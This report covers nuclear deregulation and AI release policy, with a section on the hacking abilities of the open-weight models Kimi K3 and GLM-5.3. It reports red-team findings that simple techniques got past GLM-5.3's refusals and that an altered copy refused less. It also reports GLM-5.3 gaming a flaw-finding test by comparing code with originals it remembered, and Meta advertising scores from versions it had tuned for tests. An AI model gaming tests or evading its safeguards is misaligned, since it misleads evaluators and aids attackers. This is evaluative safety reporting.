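*Breakthrough Journal*, which favours nuclear power, accepts that these machines are far from commercial plants but defends them as prototypes. When the first commercial plant is also the first real test of a design, the builders discover badly fitting parts and impractical procedures when they are most expensive to fix. This happened repeatedly during the construction of two large reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. A small prototype reveals such problems while they are cheap to fix, and the company can change the design and try again.

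Nick Touran, a nuclear engineer whose own company is not in the programme, said that trying the reactors out would be much better than talking about them, as the industry had done for 40 years. This is a good argument for building test reactors, and the RBMK gives it some support. Tests of new RBMKs revealed the defect in the control rods, but nobody told Chernobyl's operators about it. Only people who see a prototype's results can learn from them, so there is little reason to require fewer records in a programme meant for learning.

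The argument also doesn't justify hiding the rules, because a company can build a prototype just as fast when the public can read them.

Lyman called the race to July "essentially an exercise in public relations" and said that deregulation was taking the industry back to the 1950s. Criticism from people who want more reactors is more surprising. Josh Freed of Third Way, a think tank that supports a large expansion of nuclear power, wrote that meeting the July goal would be "just more noise". Hanson and Huff both warned that secrecy would damage the public trust the industry needs. Hanson may have a grievance, because Trump fired him from the NRC in June 2025, but Huff, who agrees with the department about part of ALARA, made the same point.

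Another problem is that the department now both promotes these reactors and decides whether they are safe. The old Atomic Energy Commission had the same two duties until Congress separated them. NPR obtained a memo that gives each company a "Concierge Team" to speed up its application. The teams report directly to the energy secretary, who had promised to meet the president's deadline, so a reviewer who wants to delay a design might face considerable pressure.

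### The same change, made in public

The NRC is also trying to remove ALARA. Executive Order 14300, which Trump signed on the same day as the order for the pilot programme, directed the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model. The NRC posted its proposal in its online library on 1 July 2026. Two weeks later it opened the proposal for comment until 31 August, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026).

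| | Energy Department | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
|---|---|---|
| **First sign of the change** | Staff began removing ALARA from orders by August 2025 | Published proposal, July 2026 |
| **Who saw the text before it took effect** | Ten companies | Anyone |
| **Published reasons** | None until reporters asked | A 180-page document |
| **Public comment** | None | About six weeks |

Under the proposal, the dose limits would stay the same and a "graded approach" would replace ALARA. Operators would have to take specified precautions, such as monitoring or training, once they expected doses to exceed certain percentages of a limit. The Commission argues that ALARA left inspectors and companies unsure how much dose reduction was enough. Existing plants could keep their present programmes.

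For the Associated Press report *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, McDermott (2026) asked several specialists about the proposal. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told reporters that it would remove ambiguity without lowering the standard. The industry's trade association said that plants would keep reducing doses, and they have a reason to, since work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, liked parts of the proposal. She said that under ALARA, a worker might wear a respirator and full protective clothing to avoid a small dose, but suffer more harm from the heat.

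Because the text was public, the specialists could also check it for mistakes. Lyman pointed to a change in the standard for radioactive emissions, which would rise from 10 to 25 millirem a year for a hypothetical person living at the plant's boundary. The NRC replied that real neighbours live further away and would receive much less radiation.

Higley argued that the NRC would weaken its own case for its limit on workers' doses if it removed ALARA. The NRC has kept that limit at 5,000 millirem a year, although an international commission recommends an average of no more than 2,000. It once justified the higher limit partly by pointing out that workers received far less, and ALARA had helped to keep those doses down. Critics of the Energy Department's version had no chance to raise such a point before the reviewers started using it.

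The requirement to give reasons may have restrained the Commission too. Trump had directed it to consider fixed limits below which radiation would count as safe. It decided that the science did not support them, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), an analysis by lawyers. The lawyers think that keeping the linear model will help the rule survive in court, because the Commission reached the same conclusion in 2021 and little new evidence has appeared since. Although the NRC still accepts that every reduction in dose reduces risk, it would no longer require reasonable reductions.

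An open procedure doesn't guarantee strict rules, because companies and critics both comment. In March 2026 the Commission finished a separate set of licensing rules for advanced reactors. An early draft had required operators to keep public exposure as low as reasonably achievable. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that the Commission removed the phrase after reading the comments.

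Consultation also means little if officials have already made up their minds. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* describes records of an Idaho meeting where Cohen, the Energy Department lawyer, told colleagues to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do". More than 400 people have left the Commission since Trump returned to office, with the heaviest losses among its reactor safety teams and most experienced staff. The Commission's refusal to adopt fixed safe doses is evidence that Cohen was exaggerating. Its decision on ALARA will be a harder test of its independence. In late August it was still preparing to drop the rule, according to *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026).

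### Since the deadline

In August 2026 the Energy Department rewrote its orders on a larger scale, revising 46 directives for its laboratories and nuclear production plants and cancelling four others in an effort it calls Project Velocity. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives* (2026) reports that the department said it had worked with laboratory leaders and other experts to remove outdated and duplicate requirements, and had taken some of the ideas from 30 years of outside reviews.

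On 20 November Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, senior Democrats on the congressional subcommittees that fund the department, asked its acting inspector general to investigate. In their letter, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published, they complain that the changes eliminate standard reporting of accidents and injuries. They ask whom the department consulted, whether contractors drafted any of the new text, and what safety analysis supported it. An inspector general can examine internal records that reporters have to request or get from a leak, but so far the two have only asked for an investigation.

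The two routes to approval are also starting to connect. Patel (2026) reports in *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* that on 22 October the NRC finalized a rule letting companies support a commercial application with analyses and test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the military approved. This avoids repeating good work, but a weakness in the department's orders could affect ordinary power stations unless the NRC's reviewers check how companies produced the data.

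Valar has already proposed a much larger project of about 456 reactors on federal land in Utah, which would supply 9.6 gigawatts to data centres, according to NPR's *A startup wants to build a massive nuclear-powered data center* (2026). Valar's founder was present when Trump signed the nuclear orders, and NPR describes the company as closely involved in the reforms and a beneficiary of them.

Robert Davies, a physicist at Utah State University, said in KSL's *Physicist raises alarm over proposed massive nuclear power project* that the complex might give off 26 gigawatts of heat, or about 57 megawatts per reactor. Each reactor would then produce hundreds or thousands of times as much heat as Ward 250 was producing in June. The number of reactors also adds to the risk. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one among the 456 would be about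 one in 22. However, an accident at a small reactor should release less radioactive material than one at a large plant.

The public will have more say in this project than it had in the orders. The Bureau of Land Management, which controls the land, has promised to let people comment during its environmental review. Valar wants to begin non-nuclear construction as early as the end of 2026 and start the first reactors in 2028.

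## OpenAI and Meta: two companies that reversed their release policies

An AI company can change its release policy without asking the public first, much as the US Energy Department rewrote its internal safety orders. OpenAI and Meta have each done this more than once. OpenAI promised in 2015 to share its research, stopped releasing its main language models after 2019, and published the weights of two new ones in 2025. Meta gave away its Llama models from 2023, kept its best model closed in April 2026, and released a version of it that October.

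Both companies cited safety or the public good to justify their changes, and both had money at stake. Their histories also help test the claim that open weights spread power.

### OpenAI's founding promise

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit laboratory that would "build value for everyone rather than shareholders". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Its backers, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, pledged $1 billion, so it did not yet need income from sales.

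The promise was looser than it sounded, because OpenAI did not require anyone to publish or say it would release its models. In January 2016 its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk and other founders that the laboratory should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, and Musk agreed. Sutskever wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science", although sharing would help with recruitment in the meantime.

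OpenAI published these emails in 2024 to defend itself against Musk, so it had a motive to choose ones that helped its case. Still, they show that some founders privately expected the openness to end, while the public had seen only the announcement.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. It held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), and released a much smaller one. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. The company called its decision an experiment and admitted that other researchers could probably reproduce the model.

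OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. In between, outside partners studied the risks. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The version with 355 million parameters scored 6.07, the one with 774 million scored 6.72, and the full model scored 6.91. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model, and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

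That comparison measures each model only against the one before, a weakness Tse and colleagues warn about. Between the 355-million-parameter version and the full model, the credibility score rose by 0.84, more than four times the rise in the final step. Fine-tuning posed a separate danger, since another group of partners had used it to make GPT-2 write propaganda for several ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

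Nine months without visible misuse also cannot show that the delay prevented any. In August two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing, so the delay gave people roughly six months to prepare.

Commercial motives explain little of this decision. OpenAI did create a for-profit arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. But OpenAI had no product to protect, and it published the full weights after that investment.

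### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

In June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2, only through an API. Money mattered more in this decision. OpenAI gave three main reasons for not publishing the weights. Selling access would help pay for its research, few organisations could have afforded to run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could cut off customers who misused an API. According to VentureBeat, the company considered an API "inherently safer" than releasing a model whose access it could not later adjust.

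The safety argument was sound but incomplete, since OpenAI now also had an investor and something to sell. PYMNTS's *Meta Adds 'Multimodal' Models to Its Llama AI Stable* says OpenAI made its models proprietary after Microsoft's investment. In September 2020, OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products, which gave its largest investor deeper access than ordinary customers had.

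OpenAI still published a detailed paper on GPT-3, including the model's size, its design and the sources of its training data. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it restricted information about the model as well as access to it. Its technical report omitted the model's size and design, the hardware and computing power, the training data and the training method. OpenAI attributed these omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Sutskever told the technology site The Verge that the company's earlier openness had been a mistake.

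The GPT-4 report gave safety and competition in the same sentence as reasons for withholding details, so readers could not tell which details OpenAI had withheld for which reason. Detailed training instructions might help a wrongdoer build a dangerous model. A general description of the training data seems much less likely to, and authors and artists could have used it to find out whether OpenAI had copied their work. OpenAI did publish a long account of the harmful behaviour its testers had found in GPT-4, so outsiders learned more about the model's faults than about how the company had made it.

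### gpt-oss

OpenAI's return to open weights began with competition from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in January 2025 published the weights of a model that could work through difficult problems about as well as OpenAI's best. Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that DeepSeek had reduced his company's lead and that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. Fortune (2025) also quoted Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks, who thought OpenAI wanted to reach customers who would not use ChatGPT or its API.

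On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger one can run on a single data-centre chip and the smaller one on a good laptop. Their Apache 2.0 licence allows almost any use, including commercial use. OpenAI did not publish the training data.

OpenAI knew that users could remove the models' safeguards, so it tried to find out how dangerous an altered version could become. Its researchers trained the larger model further on biology and hacking, as a well-equipped attacker might. They concluded that the altered model still fell below OpenAI's threshold for high risk and added little to what existing open models could do. This was a better test than checking whether the original model refused harmful requests, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and it could only cover methods that the researchers thought of.

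Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, a more capable model, and kept its weights closed. OpenAI could therefore win some users with gpt-oss without giving away the product that earned most of its money.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its non-profit mission. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a jury in Oakland decided in less than two hours that he had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune (2026).

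The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise. The company was meant to create value for everyone "rather than shareholders", and a non-profit foundation still formally controls it. But the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* notes that Microsoft owns 27 per cent of the company and other investors and employees own 47 per cent, which leaves 26 per cent for the foundation.

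### Meta's changing licences

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earns nearly all its money from advertising. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pointed out in 2024 that it could therefore give models away without losing sales. He also hoped that outside developers would improve Llama and save Meta from depending on a competitor's model. Nolan (2026) writes in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Llama gave Meta influence over the industry even as its rivals earned more by selling access to their models.

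Meta's conditions varied from one model to the next:

| Model | Who could download the weights | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 1** (February 2023) | Researchers whom Meta approved | No commercial use |
| **Llama 2 to 4** (2023–2025) | Anyone who accepted the licence | The largest companies needed Meta's permission |
| **Muse Spark** (April 2026) | Nobody outside Meta | – |
| **Muse Glimmer** (August 2026) | Anyone | Almost none (Apache 2.0) |
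| **Muse Spark Open** (October 2026) | Anyone who accepts the licence | Larger companies need a separate agreement to sell access |

Meta gave the weights of Llama 1 only to researchers it had screened, but somebody posted the weights online about a week after the release. From Llama 2 onwards, companies could use the models commercially unless their products already had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. The limit did not apply to start-ups that later grew to that size, so it affected only a handful of large companies, some of which were Meta's direct competitors.

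Meta called Llama open source. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI. OODA Loop's *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition* (2024) says that Llama did not meet the new definition because Meta restricted commercial use and did not disclose the training data. Meta replied that there was no single definition of open-source AI.

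Open weights helped expose a misleading claim. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised scores from unreleased versions it had tuned for particular tests. People who tried the public version could see that it did worse, and Meta later admitted what it had done (Fortune, 2026).

### Muse Spark, closed and then opened

Llama 4 disappointed many developers. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its head, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open, because more powerful AI would bring new safety concerns.

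Meta released the laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 but did not publish its weights. It used the model in its own assistant, considered offering an API to selected partners, and said it hoped to open later versions. The Next Web (2026) considered competition the likelier reason for withholding the weights, since publishing them would have shown rivals Meta's new methods while Meta was trying to catch up. This is plausible, but Meta could have had both motives.

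Meta had used other companies' open models to build Muse Spark, but for the moment it did not release Muse Spark's own weights. Quartz (2026) reports that the open models included Alibaba's Qwen and models from OpenAI and Google. Meta said that it used *distillation*, in which one model is trained on another's answers.

On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark to run on a laptop. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision* notes that users could alter the model but did not get everything used to make it. Meta also promised to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

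Meta kept that promise on 15 October. According to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*, the new model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. Meta gave the model extra safety training because people would run it outside the company's control, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026), although users can often undo such training.

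By then Meta had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, whose weights it did not release. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports Wang as saying that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Meta and OpenAI had both come to sell or use their best models and give away weaker ones.

### Zuckerberg's case against concentrated power

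Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, on the day of the Glimmer release. It argues that no single superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, could be good to everyone, because people's values conflict. He would rather distribute superintelligence widely and let people and institutions restrain one another. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now.

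The lawyer example assumes that people with the same model have the same power. Zuckerberg contradicts this when he discusses crime. He expects police and armies to stay ahead of criminals because they will have more computing power and can get "significantly more intelligence from the same models". If so, a rich company running a thousand copies of the lawyer on its case should have a similar advantage over a tenant with one.

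His discussion of biological weapons has another weakness. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have, and says that labs should change their strategy if AI starts to cause harm. Unlike a company that hosts its model, a company that has published the weights can change only its future releases.

The essay also uses "distribute" loosely. It promises free AI agents for billions of people, but Meta would run most of them on its own computers and auction extra capacity. Zuckerberg commits Meta to only "some" open-source models. He also promises a private mode that even Meta could not look into, but Axios noted that the company's policies at the time let it train on nearly every interaction with its AI service.

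Zuckerberg proposed limiting his own power by having Meta's board approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check whether each release met them. However, he holds most of the votes in shareholder elections, so he can replace directors who oppose him.

404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* calls the future Zuckerberg describes "primarily good for Meta". That may be true, but it does not refute his warning about concentrated power, which would also apply to Meta.

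### Do open weights spread power?

The answer depends on whether people want the power to use a model, build a better one, or set the terms on which others use AI. Anyone who downloads a model can use it, but building a better one takes more than the weights.

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West make the best-known case against expecting too much from open models in *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* (2024). They examine what a developer needs besides the weights. Training takes enormous amounts of data, many workers to label and correct it, and chips that a few companies design and rent out. Even the free software for building models came mainly from Meta and Google, which benefit when outsiders produce work that fits easily into their systems. Large technology companies also control many of the main channels for reaching customers. They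 conclude that open models can be useful and easier to study, but do not by themselves break up this concentration of control. They also warn that companies use the language of openness to resist regulation.

#### Power to use a model

Widder, Whittaker and West's argument is weakest for people who only want to use a model. OpenAI switched off its original GPT-3 models in January 2024, and customers who depended on them had to replace them. Anyone with a copy of GPT-2 from 2019 can still run it, and Meta's turn to a closed model in April 2026 did not disable existing copies of Llama.

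*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) applies this point to governments. A government that holds a model's weights does not have to worry that the supplier will change its rules or go bankrupt. Grogan wrote the paper after the US government excluded Anthropic from contracts in a dispute over who decides how officials may use AI. Most organisations have more ordinary reasons to leave a supplier, such as a price increase, but being able to leave improves their bargaining position even if they stay.

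Users still need somewhere to run the model. At one byte per parameter, Muse Spark Open takes up 816 gigabytes, which fits on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers with the maximum 512 gigabytes of memory each. At two bytes per parameter, a common format for training, it would need 1,632 gigabytes. Most people will therefore use a hosting company. Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* lists seven that offer the model through an API, so a dissatisfied customer can switch companies without changing models. Four services offer the weights, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft own three of them.

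The number of people who use open models is harder to measure. Zuckerberg said in March 2025 that Llama had passed one billion downloads, but one user can account for many downloads. A company that starts 100 servers a day and downloads the model to each one adds 36,500 downloads a year.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, examined 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Google, Meta and OpenAI's share of downloads had fallen sharply since 2020, while Chinese companies, community groups and independent developers had gained. Many of the newcomers adapted existing models, for example by compressing them to run on cheaper computers. This is good evidence that open weights let more people use and modify AI. But the researchers also saw signs that DeepSeek and Alibaba might come to dominate in turn,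 and found that developers were disclosing less about their training data.

#### Power to build the next model

Builders can benefit from open weights through distillation, as with Muse Spark. But Meta could use Qwen so well partly because it already had the chips and engineers to train a large model. It planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025, much of it on AI infrastructure.

Grogan thinks such spending no longer protects the leading companies. His main evidence is DeepSeek, which reported a training cost of under $6 million for a model that matched one of OpenAI's best. That figure covers only the final training of the underlying model, not earlier experiments, salaries or buying the chips, so a newcomer with $6 million could not have done the same. DeepSeek did show that a company other than the American giants could compete, and its published methods helped others. The number of organisations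 that can build a leading model has probably grown, but it is still tiny compared with the number that can download one.

#### Power to set the terms

Developers who publish a model's weights give up some control over what it may output. A company that builds on Muse Glimmer under its Apache licence does not need to ask Meta for permission.

Muse Spark Open leaves Meta with more control. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue must sign a separate agreement before it sells access to the model. DeepSeek's licence has no such requirement. A hospital that runs Muse Spark Open for its own staff is unaffected, but most users depend on hosting companies, and Meta can influence which of the larger hosts may compete for those users and on what terms.

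Meta and OpenAI also decide whether to publish another model. A business can keep using an old copy of Llama indefinitely, but it cannot make Meta publish a successor. If competing models improve and its own does not, the business may eventually have to accept another supplier's terms. It is in a much stronger position if several developers publish good models, because then no single company can end the supply of new ones.

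## Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: near-frontier models anyone can download

Two Chinese companies released strong open-weight models in the summer of 2026. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 in August and published its weights after a short delay for safety checks. Both models were nearly as good at programming as the best closed models. GLM-5.3 was also good enough at breaking into computer systems to alarm Anthropic, an American competitor.

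### What Moonshot and Z.ai released

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Meta's Muse Spark Open. Moonshot announced it on 16 July and released the weights ten days later, according to the paper *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The Decoder reports in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* that the company also published a technical report and some of its software, including tools for running AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks). Moonshot calls K3 open source, but it did not publish the training data.

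K3 contains 896 "experts", or groups of parameters, and uses 16 of them for each small piece of text, so only 104 billion parameters are active at a time, less than 4 per cent of the total. This greatly reduces computation but not memory, because the next piece of text may use different experts. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2,800 gigabytes, more than five of Apple's most powerful desktop computers can hold in memory. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a page for customers of the computer maker Dell, lists one compatible machine, a data-centre server with Nvidia's B300 chips.

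Moonshot AI released the weights under a new Kimi K3 License, which imposes extra conditions on businesses above a commercial threshold. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) describes it as a modified MIT licence, but that was the name of the licence for the previous model, Kimi K2. A company that wants to sell access to K3 should therefore read the licence itself.

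GLM-5.3 is smaller. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* says Z.ai built it on the same 700-billion-parameter base as its June model, GLM-5.2. At one byte per parameter, it would fit on two of the Apple computers. The improvement over GLM-5.2 came from more *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

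Z.ai rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding security flaws in software. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model also more than doubled its predecessor's score on a test of building *exploits*, which are programs that use a flaw to make a computer do something its owner has not allowed. Z.ai had not intended this improvement.

On 14 August Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Two weeks is very little time for such tests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told the journalists Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. Concordia later wrote a risk framework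 with Z.ai, so he was not a wholly detached observer.

### Measuring the lag

Moonshot ranks K3 below the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall. It claims better results on some tasks, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. GLM-5.3 came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in an independent ranking of difficult programming projects, KrASIA reported. In October the top eight models on the widely used Artificial Analysis leaderboard were all closed, but open models trailed them by only a few months, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

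Researchers measure this lag by asking how long ago a closed model reached the score that an open model has just reached. Britain's AI Security Institute, or AISI, published its first estimate for hacking skills in July 2026 and put the lag at four to seven months. For open models released between January and September 2025 it had been six to ten. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested general ability as well as hacking in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Both institutes' results for GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, show how much the answer depends on the test:

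| Test | Closed model with a similar result | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| **AISI: 70 separate security tasks** | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| **CAISI: hacking skills** | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| **CAISI: overall ability** | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| **AISI: a simulated attack in 32 steps** | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 7 months |

The overall lag may be longer than the lag on security tasks because a computer can automatically check whether a program runs or an exploit works, which makes coding and security skills well suited to reinforcement learning. Progress in these skills need not carry over to the others that a general test covers.

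The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes the long test as an attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Small weaknesses add up over its 32 steps. If one model succeeds at each step 98 per cent of the time and another 95 per cent, and neither can recover from a mistake, the first will complete the attack in about 52 per cent of attempts and the second in about 19 per cent. AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it used fewer scenarios and could not tell whether models failed because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan.

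None of these figures includes the time that closed developers spend using a model internally before they release it, so the lag between what Z.ai publishes and what Anthropic or OpenAI has is probably longer. The public lag is still useful to people who defend computer systems, because it is roughly how long they have to prepare between seeing what a closed model can do and facing attackers who have their own copy of a similar model.

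### Distillation

The lag may be short partly because of distillation, which Meta used openly to build Muse Spark. A company could send a closed model a million programming problems, save the answers, and train its own model to produce similar answers, all without seeing the closed model's weights. Most developers of closed models forbid customers to build competing models this way.

American officials and companies have accused Chinese developers of doing so in secret. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the security company Graphistry had alleged distillation in GLM-5.2. Z.ai did not respond to the allegation. The White House had claimed in an April memorandum that models made from such campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're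 distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, citing the hacking skills of the older GLM-5.1.

Lebovic's claim is plausible, because a developer can catch up through distillation and then improve the model with its own reinforcement learning, as Z.ai did between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Distillation also slightly weakens the case for keeping weights secret, because others can copy some of a model's skill from the answers its developer sells, and the copy lacks the monitoring that surrounds the original.

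### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

On 29 September Anthropic, which sells access to its closed Claude models, published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In it, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue that GLM-5.3 makes powerful hacking skills available to anyone, without meaningful safeguards. They compared it mainly with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders that spring because it had the same skills.

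The researchers tested the models on isolated computers, not live systems. One benchmark asked them to build working exploits for flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

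On a harder Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks. GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3 had not managed any of them, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. With only four successes, GLM-5.3's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 10 per cent.

Researchers also used the model to help look for unreported flaws. In one session it found several in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a working exploit from flaws that were already public. This took eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. That result probably matters most for everyday security, because many people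 take weeks to install an update after a flaw becomes public.

The study also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic's researchers altered a copy of GLM-5.3 so that it refused less but could still do most of its normal work.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that open weights are dangerous. It also chose which techniques to try, and its staff know Claude's defences better than anyone. The comparison is also uneven because Anthropic can screen every request that reaches its own servers, while someone who downloads GLM-5.3 gets only whatever protection is in the weights. But the study is largely about that difference, which would exist whoever ran the tests.

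The numbers are also limited evidence of actual harm. They show that GLM-5.3 can do things that earlier open models could not, which is a necessary part of a marginal-risk analysis, but not how many more successful attacks will follow, especially against networks with people watching for intruders. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use the same skills, but judge that the weak safeguards significantly help malicious users.

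Two outside bodies tested GLM-5.3, but their methods differed from Anthropic's, so neither replicated Anthropic's figures. Twelve days before Anthropic's study appeared, CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes results from 13 simulated attacks that the security company Irregular published in October. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 scenarios and 12 of 12 in separate tests, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview at building an exploit for a single program, but Irregular's results suggest it was well behind the best closed models at completing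 a whole attack.

Irregular also gave a reason to distrust high scores. It planted flaws in publicly available software and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had compared the altered code with the original, which it remembered from training. Irregular had seen closed models do this too. Known flaws in Chrome could raise a similar problem for Anthropic's larger benchmark, but memory is unlikely to explain the flaws that nobody had reported before.

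### A fault found a month later

Every model has faults that its developer misses. In a hypothetical example, two companies release equally good programming models on the same day, one closed and one with open weights. When somebody asks either model in Portuguese for a login page, it leaves out the code that locks an account after repeated wrong passwords. A month later, a programmer in Lisbon notices.

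The closed developer searches its records and finds that 3,000 of its 40,000 customers received faulty pages. It corrects the model overnight and emails those customers. Everyone who uses the model the next morning gets the corrected version, but the faulty pages remain unsafe until their owners fix them.

The open developer publishes a warning and corrected weights. People have downloaded 10,000 copies of the old weights, but the developer has no list of their owners. If owners replace 6,000 copies within a month, the other 4,000 will still produce unsafe pages. Some owners may delay because they have fine-tuned the old version and would have to redo that work.

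| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| **Detect misuse** | The developer can search the requests on its servers | The developer sees only its own hosted service and what people report |
| **Patch** | One correction reaches every user | Each owner or host decides whether to install it |
| **Revoke** | The developer can close an account or withdraw the model | Nobody can recall the copies |
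| **Notify** | The developer can write to the customers affected | The developer can only warn the public |
| **Inspect** | Outsiders see only the answers | Outsiders can examine the weights |
| **Reproduce the fault** | Outsiders can do it until the developer changes the model | Outsiders can do it at any time on the original copy |
| **Repair a copy** | Outsiders have to wait for the developer | Outsiders can retrain their own copy and share the result |

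CBS News reports that Anthropic, a closed developer, found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, then banned the accounts, reported them and strengthened its safeguards. Moonshot could not do the same for a copy of K3 on someone else's server. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that Z.ai, too, can guard only its own hosted service.

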